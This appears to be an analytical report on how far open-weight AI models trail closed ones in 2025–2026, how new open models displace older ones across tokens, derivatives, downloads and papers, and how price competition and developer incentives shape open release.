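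Some errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. The WeirdML analysts and others who run private tests often use outside hosts for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can slightly degrade a model. AISI did not try to optimise its setup for open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them a little. Closed developers may also have had an advantage on two of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, because OpenAI had access to some of the FrontierMath problems and the ARC tasks had passed through closed developers' systems. These errors may account for part of the 8-to-10-month lag on private tests. They can't explain CAISI's result on PortBench, because CAISI wrote that test and ran the open-weight models on its own servers.

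The most reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is that open models trail closed ones by six to eight months in general capability. The shorter estimates rely on public tests, release-day measurements or lenient rules for calling two models equal.

### Is the gap closing?

The gap between open and closed models clearly narrowed in the early years. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis of WeirdML results, found that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4. R1, also open-weight, came four months after o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, though it didn't fully match it on WeirdML.

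Since then the evidence has been mixed. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, and the WeirdML analysts found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. On cyber tasks, however, AISI found that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months from January to September 2025, while the two it tested in 2026 lagged by 4 to 7 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also described a general gap that had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Nagle and Yue found that the time to catch up fell from 27 weeks to 13.

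AISI cautioned that its result did not show whether open-weight models could repeat the large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch's October figure of 6 to 7 months may mean that those jumps reopened the gap, or it may just reflect a different set of tests.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that a single trend line is misleading because the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer makes an advance, such as reasoning models, and moves ahead until others work out what it did and copy it. The researchers divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measured how long open-weight models took to pass the first closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 passed o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2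 passed GPT-5.2 after 6. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are too few to establish such a trend, and a fall from 8.5 months to 6 is less than a halving. The measure also covers only the first closed model of each era, although closed developers keep releasing better ones. Leading closed models came out every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. o1-preview kept its lead for about two of these intervals, and Opus 4.5 for almost three. Open-weight developers now match a given model sooner, but closed developers release more successors in that time. Each successor is probably a smaller step than before, so the capability gap may not have grown as much as the number of successors.

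### Lambert's argument for a lasting split

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and argues that a single number for the gap doesn't show which capabilities open models have matched. Two months later, in June 2026, he explained the economic side of this view in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects. The "exponentials" are the growth paths of two parts of the industry, though he doesn't fit curves to either.

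His case starts with coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. He thinks they are the first large market where customers will keep paying much more for a better model, because customers can see that it helps them get more done. He would pay $2,000 a month for his own tools. Closed developers can then use that income to improve the whole product, since they design the model, the software around it and the computing systems together. Open-weight models have to work in many different settings, and several companies have to cooperate to serve them.

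Lambert also thinks that benchmark scores overstate how good open models are. He writes that many businesses want to switch to open models, but that these models are not yet good enough at tasks unlike those in their training. He expects their developers to eventually stop trying to match Claude and GPT and to specialise in cheap, narrow uses. He thinks that market will be worth more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but that many companies will share it. He rejects the stronger claim that closed developers will use AI to improve AI and so gain a lead that others cannot close.

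Cloutier and colleagues, however, argue that no advance stays secret for long. If every advance reaches open-weight models within about half a year, a closed developer can charge a high premium only for that half-year, and must keep making advances to keep charging it. Customers may also stop noticing improvements, because once an open-weight model can do a company's work reliably, a further gain at the frontier is worth little to that company.

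Some evidence supports Lambert's point about integration. Business Standard, citing Mozilla's report, describes independent software for running an AI agent that beat a developer's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding benchmark. Within two months, the developer had tailored its software to its newest model and overtaken the best outside alternative. Cloutier and colleagues give Anthropic's product work as one reason they still prefer Fable to Kimi K3. This advantage would not show up in a benchmark of models alone, and copying a model's weights or methods would not remove it.

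His economic prediction is less certain because it holds only if frontier improvements stay valuable to buyers for years, and the capability data can't show whether they will.

### How open developers catch up

Developers can imitate a competitor more easily when its research direction is public. Cloutier and colleagues describe how OpenAI's plans for reasoning models became visible before o1-preview appeared. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and hired Noam Brown, a specialist in the area, and by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing research on giving models more computation while they answer. The release of o1-preview then showed that the approach worked, so followers could focus on it and avoid many of the dead ends.

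The computation needed for a given capability has also fallen quickly. Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. Epoch's data include estimates for several models:

| Model | Release | Training computation (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
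| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (open-weight) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training computation. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after that model's release, with about an eighth of the computation. Thirteen months after V3, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 15 points higher with less than twice the training computation. Better data and algorithms probably account for much of this efficiency, but training on the outputs of stronger models may also have helped. The computation estimates for closed models are uncertain, and Epoch labels the one for GPT-5 speculative.

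In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the performance of frontier models within a year.

Cheaper training lets open developers follow closed ones but doesn't by itself let them overtake, because a closed developer can use the same efficient methods with ten times the computation. To pull ahead, an open developer would need more computing power or a discovery that it kept secret for a while, which is harder to do when it publishes its weights. Money for computing power may come partly from governments. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi thinks that industrial policy probably supports the Chinese developers, but that outsiders can hardly tell how much they depend on the state.

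Know-how also spreads when researchers change jobs. A paper rarely records every failed experiment or the settings that made a large training run stable, but the engineers who did the work remember them. In 2023 several researchers left Meta for Mistral, a new French company, and within months the company released open-weight models. Nobody has measured how much such moves shorten the lag.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the lag more directly. Those answers contain some of what the stronger model's developer learned through expensive experiments, so other developers can use them without repeating the experiments. Artzi argues that, if the claims of distillation are right, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

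Those claims became a political dispute in 2026, when the US science adviser accused Moonshot of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyber exploits. A distilled model learns only from the answers it sees, and the public versions of leading closed models have safeguards against exploit work, so their answers would include few good examples. This explanation is plausible for K3, but open-weight models in general are not especially weak at cyber. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in CAISI's cyber tests, compared with six months overall.

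It is hard to prove how much distillation contributed to a model's abilities. Text from closed models is all over the internet, so a new model can pick up another's style, or even its name, without its developer intending it. Even proof that a developer used some outputs from closed models would not show how much they improved its model.

The future gap will depend partly on how much distillation matters. Lambert expects closed developers to wait longer than they do now before offering their best models to outside programmers, partly to prevent distillation. If open developers depend heavily on closed models' outputs, each month of delay could add up to a month to their lag behind what closed developers have in-house. If they rely mainly on published methods and cheaper training, the delays would slow them much less and would mainly reduce closed developers' sales.

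## How a new open model replaces an older one

An open-weight model that has caught up with a closed one still has to reach users, and many of the people best placed to adopt it already use an older open-weight model. They can switch more easily than users of closed models, because the new model often runs on the same hardware and through the same software. The switch can take from a few weeks to several years, depending on whether one measures it by tokens, derivatives, downloads or scientific papers.

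### From upload to use

Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June 2026 and published the weights on 16 June under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). The files take up 1.51 terabytes. The model has 753 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts.

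To run these files, a host needs serving software, which loads the weights onto the chips and handles many requests at once. Two widely used open-source programs are vLLM and SGLang, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the minimum version of each that the model needs. Hosts offered GLM-5.2 on the day of its release, so programmers had probably prepared the software beforehand. But about two days after the upload, a user complained on the model's Hugging Face page, Z.ai's *GLM-5.2* (2026), that vLLM failed on NVIDIA's H200 chips with one of the compact number formats.

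Cloudflare's *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026) announced the model on 16 June, and Featherless, another host, offered it from the same day. By 17 June, Willison could choose among nine hosts on OpenRouter, and Vercel's gateway also had the model. Vercel's *GLM 5.2 is now available on AI Gateway* shows that a customer can switch to it by changing the model's name in one line of code.

The main improvement over GLM-5.1 was a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which grew from 200,000 tokens to a million. Some early hosts didn't yet offer the full window. Cloudflare started with about 262,000 tokens, and *Z.ai* (2026), OpenRouter's page for the model, listed 203,000 on release day.

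Unsloth, a company that compresses models, had published and tested smaller versions of GLM-5.2 by 18 June. Its page *GLM-5.2-GGUF* describes the versions with four or five bits per weight as "generally lossless". Unsloth measured this by comparing the probabilities that the original and compressed models give to each possible next token. At four bits per weight, the model still needs nearly 380 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

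SCRP (2026), a computing service in the economics department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, was one of the first organisations to replace GLM-5.1. It had switched by 20 June, although a bug in vLLM limited the context window to 300,000 tokens. Its users' programs call the model "scrp-assistant", regardless of which model SCRP is running, so all of them moved to the new model without users having to change anything.

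Fine-tuning matters less for a model this large because few developers have the hardware to do it. In one of the most popular posts on Z.ai's page in the first two days, a user asked for a smaller "Air" or "Flash" version.

The longest technical delay with a known date was 16 days, from the upload to 2 July, when NVIDIA added the model to its hosted catalogue. More hosts followed, and by mid-November OpenRouter listed 24. But the developer can be slower to release the weights than any host is to add the model. *GLM 5.3 now available on AI Gateway* shows that the successor, GLM-5.3, was on Vercel's gateway by 18 August, while SemiAnalysis still listed its weights as pending on 29 August. GLM-5.3 was in practice a closed model until Z.ai published the weights.

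Being available everywhere also didn't make GLM-5.2 dominant. Sacra's investor research, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, put Z.ai at about 570 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter in summer 2026, compared with 3 trillion for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had ranked only seventh there in March. It released V4 in late April and took first place in June, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*.

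MiniMax M2.5 probably rose the fastest. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* dates its launch to 13 February 2026, and Gülen (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* that it led OpenRouter's weekly ranking by 24 February.

### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, traced this kind of succession over more than two years among about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, a much narrower group than Laufer and colleagues studied. They recorded each model's downloads from Hugging Face, which counts any request for a model's files as a download. They also counted new derivatives with more than five downloads, leaving out copies merely repackaged for local use. OpenRouter gave them token figures for its ten most used open-weight models each month.

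Mistral led first. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were based on its models, usually Mistral 7B or Mixtral. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, after it released Llama 3 in April and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July. Alibaba's Qwen had a 1% share at the start of 2024 and began to gain substantially after the release of Qwen 2.5 that September. By February 2026, Qwen had 69% of new derivatives and Meta had 11%.

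Qwen's rise from 1% to 69% in 25 months gives an average s of about 0.22 a month in the replicator equation, so its odds doubled roughly every three months. The growth was uneven, though. Lambert and Brand describe a plateau from May 2025, when Qwen had at least 40% and was growing slowly. They also say Qwen became the leading choice as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam.

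Qwen passed Llama in downloads later, in September 2025, with a cumulative total of 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. The exact month is uncertain because Lambert and Brand changed their method that summer. Through July 2025 they used Hugging Face records and filtered out suspicious spikes, and from August they added their own unfiltered counts. That change could easily account for a margin of half a percent. By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million downloads and Llama had 476.0 million, a gap far too large to be explained by timing.

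Meta lost share much faster. Its share of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's data fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning that no Llama model was in the monthly top ten. Some people were probably still using Llama. DeepSeek took over at first, peaking at 75.6% in June 2025, but fell to 31.1% by January 2026. By then Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had 27.2%, a month after its release.

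### What persists

Older model families lose share but remain in use. From May 2025 to March 2026, Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10% of new derivatives, although their developers released few new models in that time. Llama was downloaded about 152 million times between September 2025 and March 2026, or about 25 million times a month, up from an average of about 15 million a month before. Part of that increase may come from the end of the filtering, but people and automated systems were still downloading Llama in large numbers months after it had dropped out of the token ranking.

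Model size explains some of this. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. They are cheap to run, and programmers often load them in automated software tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads. Qwen's rise in downloads, among small models that people run themselves, was therefore partly separate from DeepSeek's rise on OpenRouter, among large models that people use through hosts.

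Lambert and Brand argue that the measures agree on the main trends, and they do agree on the shift from American to Chinese models. But they can differ widely for individual models. MiMo-V2-Flash could reach its 27.2% of tokens without a comparable share of downloads, because one downloaded copy can serve any number of users.

### The Relative Adoption Metric

Because raw downloads favour small models and old ones, Lambert and Brand devised a measure that compares a model only with others of similar size at the same age:

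RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of times people or programs downloaded model m in its first t days. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at that age among the leading models in size class b. A model that scores 1 has as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its class had at the same age. Lambert and Brand chose the tenth place over the average because a single hit can raise a class's average about tenfold. They calculate scores at seven ages, from 7 days to a year.

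The scores after 30 days show how much the ranking changes (the cutoffs are rounded):

| Model | Size class (parameters) | Downloads | Tenth-place cutoff | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 10–50 billion | 5.0 million | 620,000 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5 | Over 250 billion | 4.4 million | 220,000 | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100–250 billion | 2.7 million | 210,000 | 13.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1–5 billion | 2.4 million | 500,000 | 4.8 |
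| DeepSeek V3.2 | Over 250 billion | 114,000 | 220,000 | 0.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about as many downloads as the smallest Qwen in the table, but it scored nearly three times as high because large models usually get fewer downloads. Scores also change with age. MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after 90 days, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 to 9.6.

Lambert and Brand take the high scores of GPT-OSS 120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super as a sign that American models remain popular. That is fair for this size class, but the class has few heavily downloaded models. In May 2026, its tenth-placed model had 3.5 million total downloads, compared with 39.4 million for the tenth-placed model between 1 and 5 billion parameters.

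The metric also counts only downloads, so it misses use through hosts. DeepSeek V3.2 never scored above 0.6 in its first 90 days, yet ITC.ua lists it as the fifth most used model on OpenRouter in late February 2026. Its early scores were also a poor predictor of its later downloads, which rose from 648,000 at 90 days to 16 million by 23 May, the fourth-highest total in its class.

### Which models scientists use

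Scientific papers provide a record of model use that doesn't depend on Hugging Face or a gateway. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of language models. Many papers mention models that their authors never used, and some names have other meanings: "solar" usually refers to energy, not the language model SOLAR. Dunivin therefore trained classifiers to identify actual use, and removed statements disclosing that ChatGPT had helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier that separated use from mention agreed about 89% of the time with labels produced by another language model.

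Papers that use only one family of models are the best evidence of which models researchers prefer, because the researchers had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 22.0% of these papers used Qwen, 8.6% used Llama (down from 12.0% in 2025), and 0.8% used Mistral. Papers that use several families changed more slowly. Llama still appeared in 41.3% of them, down from 58.7% in 2024, while Qwen appeared in 62.1%. Researchers who compare models have a reason to keep an old one, since it lets them compare their results with earlier papers.

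The shift to newer open models also varies by country. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. In the second group, other open-weight models, such as Llama and Gemma, were still twice as common, at 18.5%. Qwen has overtaken Llama in science as a whole, but Chinese models have not yet replaced the older Western ones everywhere. These estimates leave out many papers, because Dunivin could find the authors' countries for fewer than 40% of the single-family papers that used Qwen in 2026.

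Papers also appear long after the work behind them. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025. Its larger version became by far the most downloaded model of its size, but the family accounts for only 0.7% of single-family papers in 2026. Dunivin expects that share to rise over the coming year.

### Why tokens move fastest

Llama's decline shows how much the speed of succession depends on the measure:

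| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 37.4% to outside the top ten | 7 months |
| Share of new derivatives | 44% to 11% | 18 months |
| Share of papers that use several families | 58.7% to 41.3% | About 2 years |
| Monthly downloads | No visible fall | 6 months to March 2026 |

Chinese open-weight models as a group also gained share at different speeds on different measures. Their share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months, which implies an s of about 0.32 a month. Their share of new derivatives rose from 10% to 70% in 27 months, which implies an s of about 0.11 a month. The two measurements cover different periods, so the threefold difference is approximate.

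When a developer replaces its own model, usage can shift to the new one within weeks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 5–11 October 2026, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. DeepSeek then released an update labelled 1017, presumably for 17 October. In the week to 1 November, the update processed 48.1 trillion tokens and the older version 14.9 trillion, according to DoNews' weekly column on token use, *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*. The column explains that DeepSeek kept the same API entry point, so developers could switch without changing code.

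The rest of the older version's use lasted longer. About a month later, that version still processed 13.5 trillion tokens a week, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. By then more than 40 hosts offered the update, so the update's weights are very probably public.

Token counts can shift this quickly because they measure current use, and changing models on a gateway takes almost no effort. Single applications also send a lot of the traffic. DoNews reports a gap of 2.7 trillion tokens a week between the two leading applications on OpenRouter, so the larger one sends at least that much. The maker of such an application can move trillions of weekly tokens at once by choosing a new default model.

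Building a derivative takes more commitment. A developer who has assembled training data, found settings that work and tested the result on Llama would have to repeat much of that work for Qwen, and may wait until the next project to switch. Download counts take even longer to show that one model has replaced another, because a cumulative total never falls and automated systems keep downloading the model they were set up to use.

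Token counts can overstate how quickly users switch to a new model. Willison, citing Artificial Analysis, notes that GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per test task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. If half of GLM-5.1's users had moved to GLM-5.2 and kept doing the same work, the new model would have produced about 62% of the two models' combined output tokens. Free trials also inflate the count. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week on OpenRouter and 6.2 trillion in its first paid week.

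## Price competition among hosts, and who pays for the next open model

MiniMax's M3.1 Flash lost more than half its traffic on OpenRouter when its free trial ended, so price matters to many users of open-weight models. These models are cheap because any company with the hardware can host them and undercut the others. But that competition also leaves developers with little income from the models they publish, so most of the money for the next model has to come from elsewhere.

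### How hosts compete

A host of an open-weight model pays for chips, electricity and staff, but it doesn't have to recover the cost of training. For example, a hypothetical host might rent a server for $20 an hour and generate 10,000 tokens a second by serving many customers at once. At full load, the server produces 36 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $0.56 per million. If customers keep it busy only half the time, the cost rises to $1.11 per million. A host that charges $3 per million will lose customers to one that charges $2, and the undercutting can continue until the price is close to what the most efficient hosts spend on computing.

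Closed models don't face this kind of price competition among hosts. A developer's cloud partners usually charge the same price as the developer, so customers can save money only by choosing another model.

Demirer and colleagues measured the difference with data from OpenRouter's model pages, which list each host's price, speed and traffic. They collected current pages and took older ones from the Internet Archive. This gave them daily usage figures from January 2025, with a breakdown by host from April. They used the Artificial Analysis index to measure capability, and checked many of their findings against company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

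The number of hosts rose from 27 to 90 in about a year, but this count includes every host that had ever appeared on OpenRouter, so some may have left since. Competition was also very uneven. In the last month of the data, 137 open models had a single host and only 14 had ten or more.

To compare prices at equal capability, Demirer and colleagues fitted an equation to the prices of 152 models on 6 December 2025:

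log(input price) = a + b × (index score) + c × (1 if open, 0 if closed) + other traits

The estimate of c was about −2, which means an open model cost about 87% less than a closed one with the same score (e^−2 is 0.135). The 95% range for this discount is wide, from roughly 67% to 94%. The estimate adjusts for the developer, so it relies on the few companies that offer both kinds of model. Without this adjustment, the discount was 89% to 91%.

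Open-model prices also changed more often. In an average week, hosts changed the price of 10.5% of open-model tokens, weighted by use, compared with 0.9% for closed models. But hosts of the same model did not converge on one price. For some models, the standard deviation of hosts' prices was as high as 1.7 times the average. Faster hosts charged more, and some were over five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. A host can also save money by storing the weights less precisely or offering a shorter context window, so two hosts may not sell quite the same thing. Even so, Demirer and colleagues found the spread in prices surprisingly large. Competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing, but not every host's price falls that far.

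### What the price elasticity means

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at −1.11 by comparing hosts of the same open model on the same day, after allowing for each host's usual popularity. A host that cuts its price by 10% therefore processes about 12% more tokens and takes in about 1% more money.

This number doesn't measure how many users would leave Claude or GPT for a cheaper open model, because its data include no closed models. OpenRouter also chooses the host for some requests itself, partly on price, so its software may account for part of the response.

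The estimate also doesn't show whether cheaper AI increases total spending. Some of a host's new traffic comes from other hosts, so total use responds less to price than one host's traffic does. Demirer and colleagues doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run, but they think this could change in the long run as companies find new uses. Evidence from 2026 supports that caution. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the research company Morningstar found that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance had fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. One of its analysts nevertheless expected total spending to hold up even after a further 90% cut, if use kept growing at its current pace.

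An elasticity of 1.11 is also implausibly low as a measure of how customers eventually respond to price. In standard pricing theory, a seller facing a constant elasticity of ε maximizes profit by charging ε/(ε−1) times its cost. At 1.11, that is about ten times cost, which a host could hardly sustain while 20 others offered the same weights. Many customers probably don't check prices every day but would leave an expensive host within a few months.

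Demirer and colleagues published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, without Peng. They again put the discount on open models at about 90%, but the abstract no longer mentions an elasticity. They also report that the price of the cheapest model at a given level of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold. According to a passage from the article quoted in the blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, under Moore's law the cost of computing fell only about a hundredfold per decade. The average price customers paid per token hardly changed in 2025, however, because many moved to better models.

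### How closed developers responded

In 2025 most closed models kept their launch price until a successor arrived, but that changed in the summer of 2026. Woolf (2026) lists the price changes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and the table shows some of them in dollars per million tokens.

Cached input is text the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, which a coding agent resends at every step. Woolf puts it at 96% to 99% of the tokens coding agents use. The last column therefore shows the cost of a million tokens in a hypothetical coding job with 97% cached input, 2% new input and 1% output.

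| Model | Price from (2026) | Input | Output | Cached input | Coding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 5 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 5 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
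| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 10 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 10 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 10 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | April | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.0028 | 0.008 |

The cuts were largest among the cheapest models, where open-weight models are strongest. In June, the coding job cost 21 times as much on Luna as on DeepSeek V4 Flash at its April price. By late September it cost twice as much, and Luna's price for new input was lower than DeepSeek's.

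Anthropic and OpenAI both kept charging $10 for input and $50 for output for their top models, but Anthropic cut the price of cached input for Fable by 75%. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper for coding, but that would require cached input to make up nearly all of the bill, not just nearly all of the tokens. In the table's example, the saving is 44%. Astra still costs 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna for the same job. This range of prices lets OpenAI compete with DeepSeek for simple tasks while still charging more for hard ones.

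Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, suggests that American developers may have reached the limit of the premium customers will pay for the newest model.

It is hard to say how much of the price war open-weight models caused. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) attributes the July cuts to efficiency. One set of improvements reduced the cost of serving the model by 20%, and another made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Even if these gains don't overlap, together they lower the cost by only about 30%, too little to explain an 80% price cut. OpenAI mentions other improvements without saying how much they saved, and it may also have accepted a lower profit margin on Luna.

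Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) cites cheaper Chinese open-weight models as an added pressure. Woolf points to an OpenAI chart that compares models' quality with their cost per task. At its old price, Luna would have been a worse deal than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

But the two American companies were also competing with each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they released cheaper versions of their flagships within hours of each other on 22 September. *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, in Hindustan Times, includes an OpenRouter analysis of about 120,000 companies that use the two developers' tools. Anthropic's share of these companies' spending on the two fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. OpenAI therefore had good reason to cut prices even without DeepSeek. Open-weight competition probably explains the size of the cuts to Luna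 better than it explains the cuts to Sol and Opus.

These cuts weaken one of the main reasons to switch to an open-weight model. TechCentral.ie reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5. Unless K3.1 Pro is much better than Opus 5.5, that discount is far smaller than the 87% discount of 2025. In the replicator equation, a smaller price advantage means a lower s. Open-weight models can therefore make AI cheaper for everyone but gain fewer users than their own prices would suggest, because many customers stay with OpenAI or Anthropic and pay less.

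### Why developers give weights away

Selection also depends on a supply of new models, and hosting alone probably can't pay for them. DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash processed 48.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a week. At V4 Flash's April price, and with the mix of tokens in the coding example, customers would have paid about $400,000 for them. That comes to about $21 million a year before computing costs, and DeepSeek shares the traffic with dozens of other hosts. DeepSeek also sells directly to customers, so its total income is higher, but developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

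Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to work out why companies publish models anyway. They built an economic model with two stages and estimated it with data from Hugging Face and model documentation. In the first stage, each company decides how open to make its model. In the second, application developers choose among the models according to quality, openness and cost. If D is a model's overall appeal to these developers, its share is

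share of model j = e^(D_j) / (1 + sum of e^(D_k) over all models k)

where the 1 stands for using no model at all. A more open model attracts more developers, and its owner learns from their fine-tunes and applications. That improves the next model, which attracts more developers in turn.

Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and conclude that companies must expect large long-term benefits. The weakness is that they set the cost of openness to make companies' actual choices rational, then infer the long-term value from the part of that cost that short-term benefits don't cover. If a company published its weights to please a government or hurt a competitor, they could count that as expected learning too.

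Companies do have several other motives:

- Selling cloud services. Alibaba publishes Qwen and also rents out computing power, so it can earn money when customers run Qwen on its servers. Jamison and Yu cite a theoretical paper by Leisten (2025) in which free release pays if such services are profitable enough.
- Selling hardware. NVIDIA publishes its Nemotron models and sells the chips that most hosts use. It can profit from an open-weight model even if a competitor hosts it.
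- Weakening a rival's product. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so publishing Llama cost it few sales, while a free alternative made it harder for OpenAI to charge for GPT. Anthropic is in the opposite position, since it gets almost all its revenue from AI tools.
- Reputation. Mistral's first open-weight models quickly made the new company known to programmers and investors. In February 2024 it released a larger model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights.
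- State support. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland developed Apertus, an open model from 2025, as a public service. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.2.

Most companies probably have more than one of these motives. Jamison and Yu note that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company released Llama to gain market share and build an ecosystem around Meta. Meta may also have wanted to weaken OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can tell which motive mattered more.

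Meta's later decisions show how quickly such a policy can change. It published the weights of successive Llama models through Llama 4 in 2025. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark as Llama's successor, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark*, but kept the weights private. By then it had already lost most of its share of new derivatives to Qwen, so it had less of an ecosystem to protect. On 10 August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for lower barriers to open models in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*.

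### Would open release survive at the frontier?

A developer behind the frontier gives up little by publishing its weights, because few customers would pay the premium that a frontier developer could charge. Habibi (2025), whose work Jamison and Yu discuss, found evidence that the incentive to publish may decline as a model approaches the frontier. Meta only loosely fits this pattern, since it closed its flagship model after Llama had fallen behind.

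If an open developer released the best model in the world and published the weights the same day, other hosts could undercut it during what would otherwise be its most profitable months. Anthropic, for example, got more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. The article also cites Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open models, so they may catch up with a Claude model while it is still selling well. If the lag is six to eight months, as the wider evidence suggests, Anthropic earns most of its money before they catch up.

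It would also need far more money than it does now. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 times its annualized sales in early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow in the first half of the year at $3.9 billion and the money it has raised at $141 billion. Investors supply such sums because they expect large profits later, and they would have less reason to if every host could sell the same model.

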